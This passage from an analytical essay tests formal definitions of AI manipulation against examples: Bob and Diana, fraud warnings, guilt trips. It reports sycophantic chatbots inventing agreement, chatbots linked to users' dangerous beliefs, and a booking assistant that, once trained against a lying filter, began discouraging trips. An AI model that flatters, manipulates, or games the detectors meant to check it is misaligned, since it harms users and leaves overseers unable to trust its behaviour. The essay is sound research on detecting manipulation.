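The condition about the chatbot's own belief is also unclear. A chatbot that would agree with her whether or not vaccines were safe has no belief on the subject, so it meets the requirement not to believe the falsehood. But Starace and colleagues' version of the condition for algorithms also requires that the system would behave differently if the claim were true, and this chatbot would not. Chandra and colleagues compare such invented agreement to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which differs from lying because the speaker does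 not care what is true. Starace and colleagues argue that cases like ignorance and negligence pose no difficulty for software, because its developer decides what it operates on. That argument seems hasty here, since nobody decided that the chatbot should promote any claim about vaccines.

### The same numbers with another story

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give a general reason to expect such mismatches. They compare Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which leaves her energised, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. The two stories have identical numbers:

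| | The system leaves the person alone | The system shows videos or nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, or tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob, or energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Many people would side with the natural Bob, who wants no videos, and with the energised Diana, who wants the nudges even at times when she is tired. If they are right, the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But both cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so a rule that uses only this structure must recommend the same behaviour in both and will be wrong about at least one of them.

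The tampering and influence tests flag both Bob's case and Diana's. If the system could not change either person, it would leave both alone, because 10 is better than −100. Because it can change them, it will act on both if it maximises real-time reward over three or more steps. The formula for $M$ can distinguish the two cases only after someone has chosen the natural Bob's standard and the energised Diana's, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to provide.

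One could reject the judgement about Diana. Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging her might be paternalistic, and if she has good reason to rest, we should leave both people alone. This objection weakens the example more than the argument, which requires only one pair of stories with the same numbers and opposite answers.

A stronger objection is that the model left out something relevant. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. They also think learning methods could plausibly return the same numbers for both cases, especially since there may be no common scale for comparing Bob's scores with Diana's. These practical difficulties do not show that a fuller model could never separate the cases.

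Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model by letting a reward function score the change from one set of preferences to another. While tired, Diana may still wish to become someone who exercises, whereas Bob presumably doesn't wish to become a conspiracy theorist, so the two cases would no longer match. But another case could still match Diana's in the extended model. A recruit whom a cult has half persuaded may wish to be fully persuaded, just as Diana wishes to be energised. To explain why the recruit's wish counts for less, we would have to say how he came to have it.

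### How the influence works

Neither the arrows in a causal diagram nor Carroll and colleagues' transition rule represents how a person comes to change. Philosophers who contrast manipulation with reason are concerned with that process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which deliberately circumvents or depreciates their capacity to reason.

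Two shopkeepers might see the same red fraud warning and raise their estimates of the probability of fraud from 25% to 60%, one because he has looked up how often the warnings are right and the other because the colour alarms him. A model that contains only inputs and outputs represents both cases identically, although the warning persuaded only the first shopkeeper by giving him evidence.

A modeller could respond by representing the deliberation. The model would replace the single arrow from the warning to the estimate with a chain of arrows from the warning to what the shopkeeper notices, then to the considerations he recalls, and then to his estimate. The two shopkeepers would then respond differently to other inputs. If both learned that the warnings were right no more often than a guess, the first would return to 25% and the second would stay alarmed. In general, an influence works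 through someone's reasoning to the extent that it would have failed if the evidence had been worse. Researchers can test this by varying the evidence, without observing the reasoning directly.

This reply answers part of the objection. A richer model can show that a consideration moved someone, but the modeller still has to decide whether it was a good reason. For example, Carroll and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, such as the lung picture, give people no new information. Such a picture might distort a smoker's judgement, or it might correct it by making her give proper weight to a danger she knew about but had ignored. A model could include the weight she gives the danger before and after she sees the picture, but it could not determine the proper weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that the modeller could not infer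 the proper weight from her behaviour either.

Sound deliberation also doesn't rule out manipulation. Gorin's would-be liar gives good arguments for two months, and his listener reasons well throughout. In Chandra and colleagues' model, every step of the user's updating is explicit and none is faulty. They place their work in a tradition showing that polarisation and echo chambers can arise among ideal reasoners, so a strange belief doesn't prove that someone reasoned carelessly. Even a detailed model of the user's deliberation alone would not reveal what went wrong, because that depends on how the chatbot selected the evidence and what she assumed about that selection.

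### Shortcuts that make sense

A model of deliberation also needs a standard for reasoning well, and a perfect reasoner with unlimited time is a doubtful choice. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation to include exploiting people's heuristics. But relying on a heuristic can be the best use of limited time, as in Simon's example of the house seller, so someone who does so may be reasoning as well as anyone could in their position.

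Suppose the shopkeeper verifies every flagged order without looking into it. As before, verifying a fraudulent order saves him €20 and verifying an honest one loses him €30. Looking into an order first would always reveal whether it was fraudulent, but would take €10 worth of his time.

| Warnings that are right | Gain per flagged order if he trusts them | Gain per flagged order if he looks into each one |
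|---|---|---|
| 90% | €15 | €8 |
| 75% | €7.50 | €5 |
| 60% | €0 | €2 |
| 50% | −€5 | €0 |

As long as more than two thirds of the warnings are right, it is sensible for a user to trust them, so a marketplace that relies on his trust does not bypass his reason. If the marketplace then lets the accuracy fall from 90% to 50% without telling him, he keeps trusting the warnings and loses €5 on average per flagged order, although he is reasoning in the same way as when it served him well.

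The formula for $M$ gives two answers in this case, because "without the bias" can mean two things. Someone who could check every order effortlessly would lose nothing when the warnings got worse, so by that standard the shopkeeper's limits account for the €5 he loses, and $M$ is €5. But someone with his limits and knowledge who made the best possible use of both would also lose €5, which makes $M$ zero. Under the first standard, every human limit counts as a weakness to exploit, while under the second, a marketplace can deliberately abuse well-founded trust without counting as manipulative.

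An apparent bias can also be a reasonable judgment about the sender. In the model by Pan and colleagues, discounting a warning is an error because the sender publicly commits to a rule and keeps to it. But a real merchant who cannot check the rule, and knows that the platform's aims differ from his, has reason to be cautious.

Judging the signal instead of the person may help. Kenton and colleagues borrow the idea of a *reliable* signal from research on animal communication, where it means a signal that consistently accompanies some fact that receivers benefit from knowing. One way to make this exact is to require that receivers do better on average by considering the signal than by ignoring it. The fraud warnings are reliable in this sense at 75% accuracy but not at 50%.

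We could then say that a system exploits a shortcut when it triggers it in situations where following it no longer serves the person. Guilt is a useful guide when leaving early would hurt a friend, but not when an app pleads with every user who leaves. Fear is a useful response to the lung picture because smoking is dangerous. In these cases, the definition fits ordinary judgement better than the tampering test does. It is less helpful for the late-night viewer, who knows how tired she will be and has not misread any signal.

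### Definitions that only need to raise an alarm

An engineer might reply that a definition need not match the philosophical concept as long as it flags influence that deserves a closer look. Kenton and colleagues accept the breadth of their definition for this reason and call their approach a "safety/security mindset". Starace and colleagues reason similarly about research on deceptive AI. They grade a project by what its methods could do, whatever the researchers intend, and the grade is the worst of its scores on five dimensions.

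This defence works for definitions whose only fault is flagging too much. Among the four tested here, the influence test fits that description, but it flags every case, so an engineer can't use it to decide where to look first. The tampering test flags the tutor and misses the guilt trip, so caution cannot justify it. Kenton and colleagues' verbal definition does better. It covers the warning, the guilt trip and the sycophant, whose user adopts a false belief and rewards the chatbot with approval. However, it uses terms such as "faulty mental state" that have no formula.

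How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. If it only sends a conversation to a reviewer, it wastes some of the reviewer's time, though this can add up. If one conversation in 1,300 is seriously risky, the rate *Who's in Charge?* found for distorted views of reality, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 72 false alarms for every correct one.

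If a false alarm blocks the behaviour, people lose the tutor and the health warning. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that tutoring software would be effectively useless if it did not try to change what students believe. They add that someone could meaningfully consent to such influence, for example by asking a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. Blocking it would override her request. If an alarm can lead to punishment, a false one may be a serious injustice, and legal systems differ in how far they guard against this. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation of financial markets is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while British law does not require intent.

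Missed cases of manipulation can do much more harm than false alarms and are harder to discover, because a person whose beliefs have changed may be content with the result. Chandra and colleagues cite a project that has documented almost 300 cases in which people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths, although such links do not prove the chatbots were responsible.

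Both kinds of error matter most when developers train a system against the definition, because training then favours whatever the definition misses. A penalty for exploited tampering would steer a companion app away from cultivating long-term attachment, but not from pleading with people who say goodbye. Similarly, the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained with a filter stopped lying and began to discourage trips instead.
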